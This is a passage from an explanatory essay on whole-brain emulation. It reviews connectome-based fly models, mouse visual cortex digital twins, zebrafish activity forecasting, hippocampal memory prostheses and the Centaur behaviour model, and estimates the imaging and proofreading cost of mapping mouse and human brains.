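- The engineers chose the links between brain and body by hand, including how sharply the fly should turn for a given amount of neural activity. They used a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons.
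- The visual activity was "somewhat decorative", in the company's words, because it had little influence on what the fly did.
- Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

The company compared its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It also cautioned that the demonstration didn't prove that structure alone was enough to recover everything a fly does, so it was claiming much less than having uploaded a fly.

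Some of the strongest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. The foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body's built-in controllers for walking and grooming hide the brain model's mistakes. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a tidy step. The surroundings were also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. A short program that groomed when dusty, ate when touching food and otherwise walked towards it would probably have produced a similar video. The foundation adds that the glowing neurons on display came from the visual model, while the separate model by Shiu and colleagues selected the behaviour. It wants developers to test an emulation by comparing its internal activity with a living fly's, including when the fly isn't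 performing a task.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a related point with an experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and used deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs and the model reveals nothing about either animal. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported the experiment about two weeks after the company's announcement. In the same article, Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model the company had used, said that any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

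Brunton's experiment differs from Eon Systems' method. The Transmitter reported that the company had also used deep reinforcement learning to connect brain and body, but the company's own account describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. In both cases, if the walking skill is in the controllers or in a trained link, seeing the fly walk is no evidence about the brain model.

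Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 fly brain study, is head of engineering at Eon Systems. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say the result was not a full copy of a fly, and that he would rather call it a digital twin or an embodied model. By the standards of the 2025 report he co-wrote with Zanichelli, the virtual fly isn't even a minimal emulation, because it lacks neurons with internal compartments, full plasticity and interacting neuromodulators.

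None of this counts against the 2024 study, in which Shiu and colleagues compared their model's predictions with living flies and ran the model with shuffled connections as a control. The company had published neither kind of test for the virtual fly, and Turaga said that without more detail nobody could tell whether it was any more accurate than a random network.

### A complete male fly and its video games

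One gap in the virtual fly was its missing nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, where much of the processing that turns commands into leg movements happens. The map that Shiu and colleagues used covers only the brain. A newer map of a male fly includes both the brain and the nerve cord. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, reports that version 1.0 of this map contains more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million connections, and that Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia worked on it for a decade. In principle, researchers can now trace a signal from the senses through the brain and out to the neurons that drive the muscles.

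Within days of the map's release in September 2026, programmers posted videos of "fly brains" playing games. Gizmodo described one project in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity operates the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells as a teaching signal. A video of another project shows Mario jumping around and repeatedly bumping into walls.

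The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most such demonstrations whose code he could find don't show a full loop from sensation to movement running through the fly's wiring. One demonstration plays Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. The demonstration's developer said that it had overlearned a single song and couldn't play others. It hardly used what it saw, so it had in effect memorised a sequence of movements.

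Other projects place a flexible trainable program between the simulated neurons and the game controls. This program can learn to play from almost any activity that varies with the picture on the screen, as the trained link in Brunton's experiment did with a worm. Some programmers instead train the connections themselves by backpropagation, which produces a network with a fly's pattern of connections but with connection strengths learned from the game. Mineault says of both methods that "the connectome is beside the point".

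To test how much the wiring contributes, the programmer could repeat the training twice, once with the connections shuffled and once with the simulated neurons removed and the game connected directly to the trainable program. If all three versions played equally well, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing. If the version with the real wiring learned faster or coped better with new levels, that would be an interesting discovery. Mineault is glad that people are trying these experiments and thinks some may yet lead to real science.

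### Mammals

Mineault also points out that flies are a favourable case, because their brains are very similar from one individual to the next and their wiring determines much of what each circuit does. In a mammal's cortex, what a circuit does depends more on learning. No one has a complete wiring map of a mammal's brain, either. The largest piece of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped densely is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons, so simulations of mammalian brains rely on estimated wiring.

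The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded in Lausanne in 2005, aimed to build detailed digital versions of rodent brains and eventually a human one. In 2015 his team presented a simulation of roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 multicompartment neurons and 37 million synapses. Nobody had traced the connections in such a piece of cortex, so the team filled a virtual volume with copies of neurons whose shapes they had reconstructed, placed possible synapses where branches came close together, and removed some until the numbers matched measurements from real tissue.

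The model reproduced several experimental results the team hadn't used to tune it. It also switched between synchronised and irregular activity when the team changed the simulated calcium level. This is useful evidence that general rules can replace some of the missing wiring, at least for the overall behaviour of a small piece of cortex. But the piece had no body and no task, and the model didn't store anything a particular rat had learned. The project ended in 2024 without simulating a whole mouse brain at this level of detail.

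In 2009 Markram said that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. This ambition led to the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management. The project then changed its leadership and concentrated more on brain atlases, shared data and computing tools for other researchers. It cost about €600 million and produced a research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. This outcome is good evidence against Markram's timetable, but weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because the project largely stopped pursuing it.

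Larger simulations have followed. In late 2025 researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate about 9 million multicompartment neurons with 26 billion synapses, roughly the scale of a whole mouse cortex. They based the wiring on data about cell types and the links between regions. The densely mapped cubic millimetre contains little more than one percent as many neurons, so most of the simulation's individual connections can't have come from a traced map.

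Schons reports that a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a human-scale simulation in 2024, with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed, which would have taken about ten hours. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, which Schons considers five to ten times too few.

The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain. Schons describes the scan's resolution as a million times coarser than the width of a cell, but that ratio fits volume much better than width. A scan like this can show roughly which regions are strongly linked but not which neurons connect to each other, so the team had to guess those connections. The Fudan simulation shows that a computer can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. It provides almost no evidence about whether a copied brain would think,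 and nobody should expect a network with guessed connections to contain that person's knowledge.

### How much does the wiring determine?

Lappalainen and colleagues tested what the wiring contributes by removing parts of their method. When they kept the full map but set the 734 unknown numbers at random, the model still predicted quite accurately which cells respond to light appearing and which to light disappearing, but it predicted poorly which cells detect the direction of motion. When they kept the training but gave the model only the connections between cell types, without the detailed pattern between individual cells, it predicted neural activity poorly. The map, together with knowledge of which connections excite and which inhibit, was therefore enough to determine the cells' simple responses to light, but predicting which cells detect the direction of motion required both the detailed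 map and training on the task.

Even combining the map with training on a task didn't always lead to the right mechanism. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 trained versions, some had these cells responding to upward motion, some to downward, and some to neither. The upward group had an average error of 5.297 on the video task and the downward group 5.316, a difference of less than half a percent. A researcher with only the map and the task score would have had little basis for choosing between them. However, measuring this one cell type's preferred direction in a living fly was enough to pick out the versions that were also right about two of the types that feed into it. A few well-chosen recordings may therefore make up for much of what a map lacks.

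Wiring maps are more informative when connections are sparse. In another experiment, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of individual units from the connections and the task alone. When units had 10 percent of the possible connections, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85. With 80 percent, it fell to 0.38. When the researchers also had rough estimates of connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. These results are encouraging because real brains are sparsely connected, and they suggest that measuring the strength of synapses would be worth considerable effort. But the artificial networks were small and simple, and they lacked the chemical signalling that surrounds real synapses.

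Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the heads of worms with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took routes that one would not have predicted from the anatomical map, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals they release outside synapses. A model therefore needs to include which cells release each chemical and which have receptors for it.

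A review titled *Connectomes* describes a simulation built from a map as "a twin of the wiring", running under assumed dynamics in a single state. This description fits the fly models well. They can predict which neurons take part in a quick reaction to sugar, dust or movement, but a real fly reacts differently when it is hungry, tired or looking for a mate. The fly models that researchers have checked against living animals also don't change their connections with experience. They are evidence that wiring explains much about some reflexes and some early stages of vision, but researchers haven't yet used them to test whether a copied brain could learn something new.

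## Can the brain's functions be learned from recordings?

Researchers who build models from a connectome start with the wiring and have to guess or train much of what the neurons do with it. Researchers can instead leave out the wiring, record the activity of neurons or the choices of people, and train a general-purpose artificial network to predict the recordings. This is the most direct form of functional modelling. When the network predicts how particular recorded neurons will respond to new inputs, neuroscientists call it a digital twin of those neurons.

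### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of about 135,000 neurons across several visual areas of the cortex in 14 awake mice watching videos. The mice carried a gene that makes excitatory neurons glow when they are active, and a microscope measured the glow six or seven times a second. A clamp held each mouse's head in front of a screen, but the mouse could walk on a treadmill, and a camera followed its eye.

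The network that learned from these recordings has four parts. The first calculates what the mouse could see, given where its eye was pointing. The second uses the mouse's walking speed and pupil size to represent its state of attention. Both feed into the third, the core, which turns the recent video into a large set of visual features. The fourth, the readout, gives each recorded neuron its own position in the image and a set of weights, and predicts the neuron's activity as the weighted sum of the core's features at that position. Training adjusts all four parts together to match the predicted activity to the recorded activity as closely as possible.

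To score the model, the researchers used videos that had played no part in training and correlated its predictions with the mice's responses. Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same video plays. They therefore divided the correlation by an estimate of the best that any model could reach:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

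If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with a neuron's responses, and noise would limit a perfect model to 0.6, the model scores 0.67. The new network scored 25 to 46 percent higher than an earlier leading model on three recordings that had been used for that model.

Recording time is scarce because mice stay attentive and equipment stays stable for a limited time. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to each of four new mice. Less than half an hour of video was enough to bring the median neuron's score above 0.65 in every new mouse, while networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. A core trained on some mice could hardly help with others unless their visual cortices computed similar things, so part of what it learned must apply to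 mice in general.

Although the model was trained only on natural videos, it could also predict neurons' responses to still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of moving dots. For the striped patches, 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching natural video were enough for it to score above 0.55. For the 11 percent of neurons with the highest predicted sensitivity to a pattern's angle, the model's estimate of the angle that drew the strongest response was typically about 4 degrees from the measured one.

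Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation it accounts for, so a score of 0.65 means the model captured only about 42 percent of the variation a perfect model could have predicted. The model also covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that were watching passively.

The twin's neurons don't send signals to one another. Each one takes its activity directly from the shared core, so silencing half of them would not change the rest. The twin therefore can't show how one real neuron affects its neighbours, and by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions it is a simulation of visual cortex rather than an emulation.

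Within those limits a twin is very useful, because researchers can run far more experiments on it than on a living mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million images per neuron. The researchers acknowledge that relying on predicted responses needs careful justification, and they kept only neurons whose responses the twins predicted well. The network's design may also bias the results. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a twin tended to place the part of the screen that a neuron responds to nearer the centre than a traditional method did, though the error may lie in the traditional method.

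The twin's weights also contain some information about anatomy, although its training included none. Wang and colleagues used a neuron's readout weights to predict which of four visual areas it came from, and were right 68 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. They predicted its type from 11 possibilities with 32 percent accuracy, against 9 percent by chance. Related studies found that the weights also help predict which neurons connect. The weights give useful hints about structure, but far too little information to reconstruct the wiring.

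### Forecasting a whole brain

Predicting how neurons react to a video is easier than predicting what a brain will do next, because the video provides much of the information needed. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets the harder task for an entire vertebrate brain. It uses recordings from a six-day-old zebrafish, which is transparent enough for a microscope to record 71,721 neurons at once. For about two hours, the fish experienced nine visual conditions, including flashes, moving dots and darkness, while sensors on its tail detected its attempts to swim.

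The task is to predict every neuron's activity over the next 32 frames, or about 30 seconds. A model receives either the last 4 frames of activity or the last 256, which cover nearly four minutes. For each future frame, its score is the mean absolute error across all *N* neurons:

MAE = (1/N) Σₙ |âₙ − aₙ|

Here *âₙ* is the predicted activity of neuron *n* and *aₙ* is the recorded activity, so a lower score is better. Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two methods that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response from earlier times the fish saw the same part of the same pattern.

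Most of the models beat these methods overall. But when the models received only four frames, just 53 of 120 test runs beat the lookup method at predicting activity 30 seconds ahead. With four minutes of activity, one of the best models predicted each neuron's activity without using data from the other 71,720. Neurons influence one another, so data from the others should help. Lueckmann and colleagues suspect that the models they tried don't use it well. They also left one of the nine conditions out of training. In that condition, a network that worked directly on the microscope video was the most accurate for the next frame, but it lost this advantage when predicting further ahead.

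Nobody knows how low the forecasting error could go. Some of the fish's activity is random, and some depends on smells, touch or neuromodulators that the experiment didn't measure. The researchers were still reconstructing the same fish's connectome when they published the benchmark. Once they finish it, modellers will be able to test directly how much knowing the wiring improves a forecast.

### A model in place of a brain part

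A model that predicts well may still be unable to do a brain region's job. Testing whether it can requires connecting the model to a brain and seeing whether the brain can use the model's output. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that a device that bypasses a damaged region has to restore the signals the region would have sent on.

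Researchers at the University of Southern California and Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center have tried this in the hippocampus, which helps to form new memories. Within it, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. Their model predicts when each recorded CA1 neuron will fire from the recent spikes in CA3:

w = u(x) + a(y) + ε, with a spike whenever w ≥ θ

The term *u(x)* is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, *a(y)* is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, and *ε* is noise. The researchers fit these terms to recordings, which doesn't require tracing synapses or knowing what the spikes mean.

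*Memory Prosthesis* describes using the model to replace a damaged connection in rats. The team chemically damaged the link between CA3 and CA1, then used a chip to read the CA3 signals and stimulate CA1 with the model's predictions. A rat succeeded in a memory task more than 90 percent of the time with the chip and less than 50 percent without it.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) tested a less ambitious version in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. The researchers fitted the model to recordings from trials the patient answered correctly, then stimulated CA1 with the patterns it predicted while the patient looked at new images. Eight patients received this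 stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

Performance improved by 37 percent on this task and by 35 percent on a later test, in which patients had to recognise images from up to 75 minutes earlier. These figures are relative to each baseline, so a 35 percent improvement would take someone from 60 percent correct to 81 percent. The current alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, since *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of such devices, reports that the model's patterns worked significantly better than random ones of the same strength and frequency.

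Later results were more modest. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) analysed 25 patients from the same pool, some of whom received stimulation based on a different model. In patients with no history of head injury, recognition was 71 percent without stimulation, 72 percent with a random or mismatched pattern, and 81 percent with the matching pattern. Roeder and colleagues concluded that patients with head injuries benefited more, although in their combined averages every group gained about 10 percentage points.

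The patients' own hippocampus was still working throughout, and Hampson described the device as a boost to memory rather than a replacement for it. The 2018 model also didn't account for what a patient was trying to remember. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic ... of stimulus features and categories*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested fixed stimulation patterns for particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools, in 14 patients. The patterns significantly changed memory in 22.4 percent of patient-category combinations, and roughly a third of those changes were for the worse. *Advances in neuroprostheses* fairly describes current memory prostheses as "largely exploratory".

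The rat experiment is nonetheless evidence for functional modelling, because it shows that people can replace a small part of what a brain does without understanding the signals involved. But they need recordings of that part doing its job, and Roeder, Riley and colleagues point out that these may be impossible to get from a patient whose memory has already failed. Anyone who wanted to build a mind from such parts would need recordings of every part at work, in enough situations to cover whatever the finished mind might have to do.

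### Learning from what people choose

Behaviour is much easier to record than neurons. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each person's next choice, and named the result Centaur.

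Each model's score was the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice each person actually made, so lower is better. On people outside the training data, Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

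Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments that had been changed from those in its training data. One task in that data was about spaceships looking for treasure, and the changed version was about magic carpets. Another change added a third option to a game with two. Centaur also beat Llama on logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training. When it played one of the games by itself, using its own earlier choices instead of a person's, its average score was 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8.

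Critics doubt that any of this shows how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, question whether the model understands its instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* says they accuse the model of overfitting, which means memorising patterns specific to its training data and doing poorly on anything new. Centaur's success with new people and modified tasks is evidence against overfitting in that strong sense. But the modified tasks shared a format with the originals, and people's choices follow habits, such as repeating whatever worked last time. A model could use those regularities to predict choices without relying much on the instructions.

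Centaur's superhuman abilities are harder to explain away. Critics told Science (2025) that it could recall far more digits than a person can and respond faster than humanly possible. Something in the brain limits people's memory for digits, and a model with the same mechanism would have a similar limit. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise disputes the inference that a model that matches people's choices shares their mechanisms. Binz and colleagues do say that turning the model into a theory of cognition is future work, and Pirolli and colleagues acknowledge that Binz's team toned down its claims before publication.

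Centaur got most of its general ability from Llama. The extra training increased the number of weights by only 0.15 percent. The ten million human choices used in that training, at one or two bits each, contain less than three megabytes of information. That may be enough to make a capable model choose more like a person, but it seems very unlikely to be enough to create the ability to reason.

The same arithmetic strengthens Zanichelli and colleagues' case against a language model trained on one person's diary. A person who wrote 1,000 words a day for 50 years would produce about 18 million words. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so the whole diary would hold about 14 megabytes. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, a brain holds about seven million times as much. The model would have to fill nearly all of that gap with what it had learned from other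 people's writing, so although it might still be intelligent, most of its mind would not be the diarist's.

### Many mechanisms, one set of recordings

More data would help with the diary, but some gaps remain however much data of the same kind researchers collect. Suppose they record a small circuit with input *x* and output *y*, and find that under steady input the output always settles at twice the input. They might model it like this:

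y(t) = a·x(t) + b·y(t−1)

Here *a* is the strength of the input and *b* is the strength of feedback from the circuit's previous output. Under a steady input *x*, the output settles at a·x/(1 − b). Therefore, any values of *a* and *b* that make a/(1 − b) equal to 2 fit the recordings perfectly. The table shows three such circuits with an input of 10.

| Circuit | a | b | Normal output | Output with feedback silenced | Output with feedback 10 percent stronger |
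|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate feedback | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Strong feedback | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 200 |

Nobody could tell these circuits apart by their normal output, but they would behave very differently if a drug or a little learning strengthened the feedback. A year of recordings with steady inputs would give a more precise estimate of the ratio but wouldn't reveal *a* or *b*.

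A brief input would distinguish the two circuits if the recording equipment were fast enough. If the input lasts for one time step, the circuit without feedback produces 20 and stops. The circuit with strong feedback produces 2, then 1.8, then 1.62, and so on. These smaller outputs also add up to 20, so a slow microscope that summed the whole response would record the same value for both circuits. The zebrafish recordings could well have this ambiguity, because they have one frame every 0.9 seconds, while spikes last about a millisecond.

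The same problem arises in real circuits. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the neurons. More than 400,000 versions produced a rhythm within the range seen in living animals, and some of these differed greatly in their synapses and neurons. If such different three-neuron circuits can produce similar rhythms, recordings of a rhythm in a larger circuit are unlikely to be enough to identify its mechanism.

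Knowing the wiring helps, but it is often not enough to predict what individual neurons do. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained artificial "student" networks to reproduce the output of "teacher" networks that stood in for the brain. Each student had the same connection strengths as its teacher, but the teacher's neuron properties were unknown. A student could often match the teacher's overall output while its individual neurons behaved differently. Adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was often enough to make the rest of the student's neurons match as well. Students without the wiring needed recordings from far more of the teacher's neurons. Similarly, in the fly vision models of Lappalainen and colleagues, measurements of one cell type helped to identify the better versions.

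Even complete recordings may not lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from the early days of home computing. Their simulation reproduced its 3,510 transistors and could run three video games, including Donkey Kong. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two. A careless researcher might conclude that these transistors were specific to that game, but they would really be doing some simple job that the other games happened not to need. The methods revealed many patterns in the chip's activity but not how it processes instructions.

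This study is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extract the brain's principles from recordings, but more encouraging for emulation, because the simulated chip ran the games correctly. Its makers had copied the wiring from photographs and knew how a transistor behaves, so they didn't have to work out from the chip's activity how it plays Donkey Kong. Researchers have much less reliable knowledge of how neurons behave.

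### Narrowing the options by intervening

Defenders of modelling from recordings can reply that researchers can also intervene in the circuits they record. The circuits in the table all produce the same normal output, but silencing the feedback once is enough to tell them apart. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend intervening because passive recordings often can't determine a model's parameters. They note that researchers can now realistically propose using light to activate or silence chosen neurons, and so measure how each neuron in a small nervous system, such as the worm's, responds to its inputs.

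Experimenters can also intervene through the senses. If two models fit the existing recordings equally well, researchers can search for an image on which their predictions differ most and show it to the animal. Digital twins make this search easy. Neuroscientists already use them to design images that should excite a particular neuron as strongly as possible. Tests on living animals have often shown these predictions to be correct.

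Interventions work best when researchers have some idea of which neurons to test. The worm's 302 neurons form about 45,000 pairs, and testing each pair for one second would take less than 13 hours. A fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 10 billion pairs, which would take about 310 years at the same speed. A wiring map would make the list much shorter by showing which neurons connect, and stimulating many neurons at once would save more time. But the effect of a stimulus can depend on whether the animal is hungry or alert, so researchers would need to repeat some tests in different states. In human brains, it would also be hard to record from enough cells to see what a stimulus did.

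### Does the mechanism matter if the goal is intelligence?

A wrong mechanism is a serious fault in a copy of a particular brain, even if it fits all the data, because the copy could behave quite differently from the original in a new situation. But someone who only wants a circuit that doubles its input can use any row of the table. Similarly, someone building general intelligence doesn't need Centaur to forget digits as people do, because a better memory is an advantage.

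The limit partly remains, though. General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar situations, where models that fit the same data begin to behave differently. A builder can accept a model that departs from the brain in a new situation if it still does something sensible, but a good fit to old recordings can't guarantee that. The builder can only find out by testing the model's abilities directly, and a builder who can do that has less reason to care whether the model matches a brain.

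Another difficulty is that the mouse twin, like an emulation with frozen connections, doesn't learn from experience. Recordings over weeks might reveal something about how a real mouse's brain learns, but several learning rules could produce the same changes during the experiment and different ones later. A builder could instead give the model a learning method from machine learning, but that method would have to be good enough to replace the brain's own.

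A model's abilities also depend on what the animal was doing when it was recorded. A mouse watching videos on a treadmill isn't solving difficult problems, so even a perfect model of its visual cortex would only reproduce mouse vision. Writing is a far richer record of human thought, and language models are networks fitted to enormous amounts of it. Their success is the best evidence that a network can gain broad abilities by fitting what people produce, without reproducing the mechanism behind those abilities. It is weaker evidence for learning from the brain, because language models are trained on text without any neural recordings.

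## What would it take to copy a human brain?

Recordings leave much of a brain's inner workings undetermined, so a faithful copy has to start from the tissue. Researchers would preserve a brain, slice or expand it, image it at very high magnification, trace every neuron through the images and correct the mistakes. They would then assign electrical and chemical properties to each neuron, run the model and check that it behaves as the brain did. Nobody has yet completed this sequence, even for a worm.

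People have been wrong before about what is impossible in brain mapping. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue. Researchers have since imaged about that much cortex from a mouse and from a human, although they have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons in either sample.

The table compares the largest results measured so far with estimates of what a human brain would need. The brain's volume comes from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), and most of the other figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

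| Step | Largest result so far | Human brain | Missing factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging at synaptic resolution | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex | 1.2 million cubic millimetres | 1.2 million |
| Proofreading, any species | 166,000 neurons (male fly) | 86 billion neurons | 520,000 |
| Proofreading, human tissue | 104 neurons | 86 billion neurons | 830 million |
| Recording activity | 20 million readings per second | 17 trillion readings per second | 860,000 |

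A millionfold shortfall is easier to close if the work can run in parallel. For example, 1,000 times as many microscopes, each 100 times faster and running for ten times as long, could do a million times as much imaging. That works for dead tissue, but a living brain is different because every neuron has to be recorded at once.

### Preserving, slicing and imaging

Preservation starts with chemicals that fix the tissue in place. *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography* notes that fixing and drying tissue for electron microscopy distorts its structure, which could mislead anyone who estimates a synapse's strength from its size.

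Researchers also have to stain the tissue with osmium, a heavy metal that makes cell membranes visible. The 2020 proposal *The Mind of a Mouse* lists staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly among the hurdles to mapping a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's and is roughly 13 times as wide. The time a chemical takes to soak in from the surface grows with the square of the depth, so the stain would take about 180 times as long to reach the middle of a human brain. Researchers could cut the brain into slabs first, but then they would have to match up every nerve fibre across the cuts.

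Slicing creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Lab Manager reports that Allen Institute researchers cut their cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into more than 25,000 slices. At that thickness, a fibre running 10 centimetres through a human brain would cross about 2.5 million slices. If the equipment lost or tore one slice in 10,000, anyone tracing the fibre would have to bridge about 250 gaps.

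The human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, took a year to image, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. At that pace, a whole human brain would take more than a million years. Balwit writes in *Barcoding Brains* that a mouse brain would need about 20 electron microscopes running around the clock for five years. Together they would capture 3.2 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. Scaled by volume, a human brain would need 48,000 microscopes for the same five years. Even facilities with hundreds of electron microscopes would probably cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*.

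The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least 2 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that new methods can compress such images by up to 128 times, which would still leave about 16 million terabytes.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software first traces each neuron, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two separate neurons. People then find and fix these errors. For the male fly, this took 29 proofreaders three years, and *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* estimates the total effort at 44 person-years. With a working year of 2,000 hours, that is about half an hour per neuron.

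Mammalian neurons usually take much longer to correct. Schons says one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 corrections to the reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex by September 2024, and some cells were still far more complete than others. E11 Bio (2025), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, notes that this work produced comprehensive tracings of only about 1,500 neurons.

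Some mammalian cells are quick to proofread, though. *Eyewire II* reports that the median time in a mouse retina ranged from 2 minutes for one broad class of cell to 41 minutes for another. Because the times vary so much, the work for a whole brain is hard to estimate. If all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain took 40 hours each, proofreading would take 1.4 million person-years. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimates about 100,000 person-years with the technology of 2023, or just under three hours per neuron.

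Proofreaders don't have to examine everything with equal care. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program, tested on the male fly, that found 90 percent of the necessary joins with 20 percent of the effort. Proofreaders also may not need to fix every error. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, found that simple measures of the whole network stabilize predictably as corrections accumulate, which helps researchers decide when to stop. A network with the right overall statistics can still have many wrong connections. Such a network might be good enough for a generic human-like mind, but it would be a poor basis for copying somebody's memories.

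### A mouse for $100 million?

Wellcome recommended aiming for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion, and Schons says the whole job could have taken up to 17 years. E11 Bio later claimed that it and its collaborators could deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million.

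*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) explains the reasoning. Payne, who founded E11 Bio, expects imaging to cost a tenth of what it does with electron microscopes, and the software's first tracing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper. Applying those savings to Wellcome's estimates gives the following budget.

| Step | Wellcome's estimate | With Payne's projected savings |
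|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million over 5 years | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing by software | $800 million over 2 years | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion over 7–15 years | At most about $70 million, if the total is $100 million |

Every figure in this table is a projection. To meet the target, proofreading would have to cost no more than about 1 percent of Wellcome's lowest estimate. The project also couldn't afford to keep its raw images in the cloud, which Payne says would cost more than $1 billion, so computers would have to compress them as they arrived.

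The claim relies partly on expansion microscopy. Ordinary light microscopes can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, which is too coarse to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. Researchers solve this by soaking the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the proteins apart evenly. If the tissue becomes 20 times as wide, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. Its volume grows 8,000-fold, so a mouse brain would become about 4 litres of gel and a human brain nearly 10,000 litres.

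Expansion also lets researchers attach fluorescent dyes to particular proteins and see some of the tissue's chemistry as well as its shape. Zanichelli and colleagues report that expansion has achieved a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, enough for dense tracing. Separately, researchers have used it to image whole mouse brains quickly, but at lower resolution. Mapping a whole brain requires a single system with both that speed and the higher resolution.

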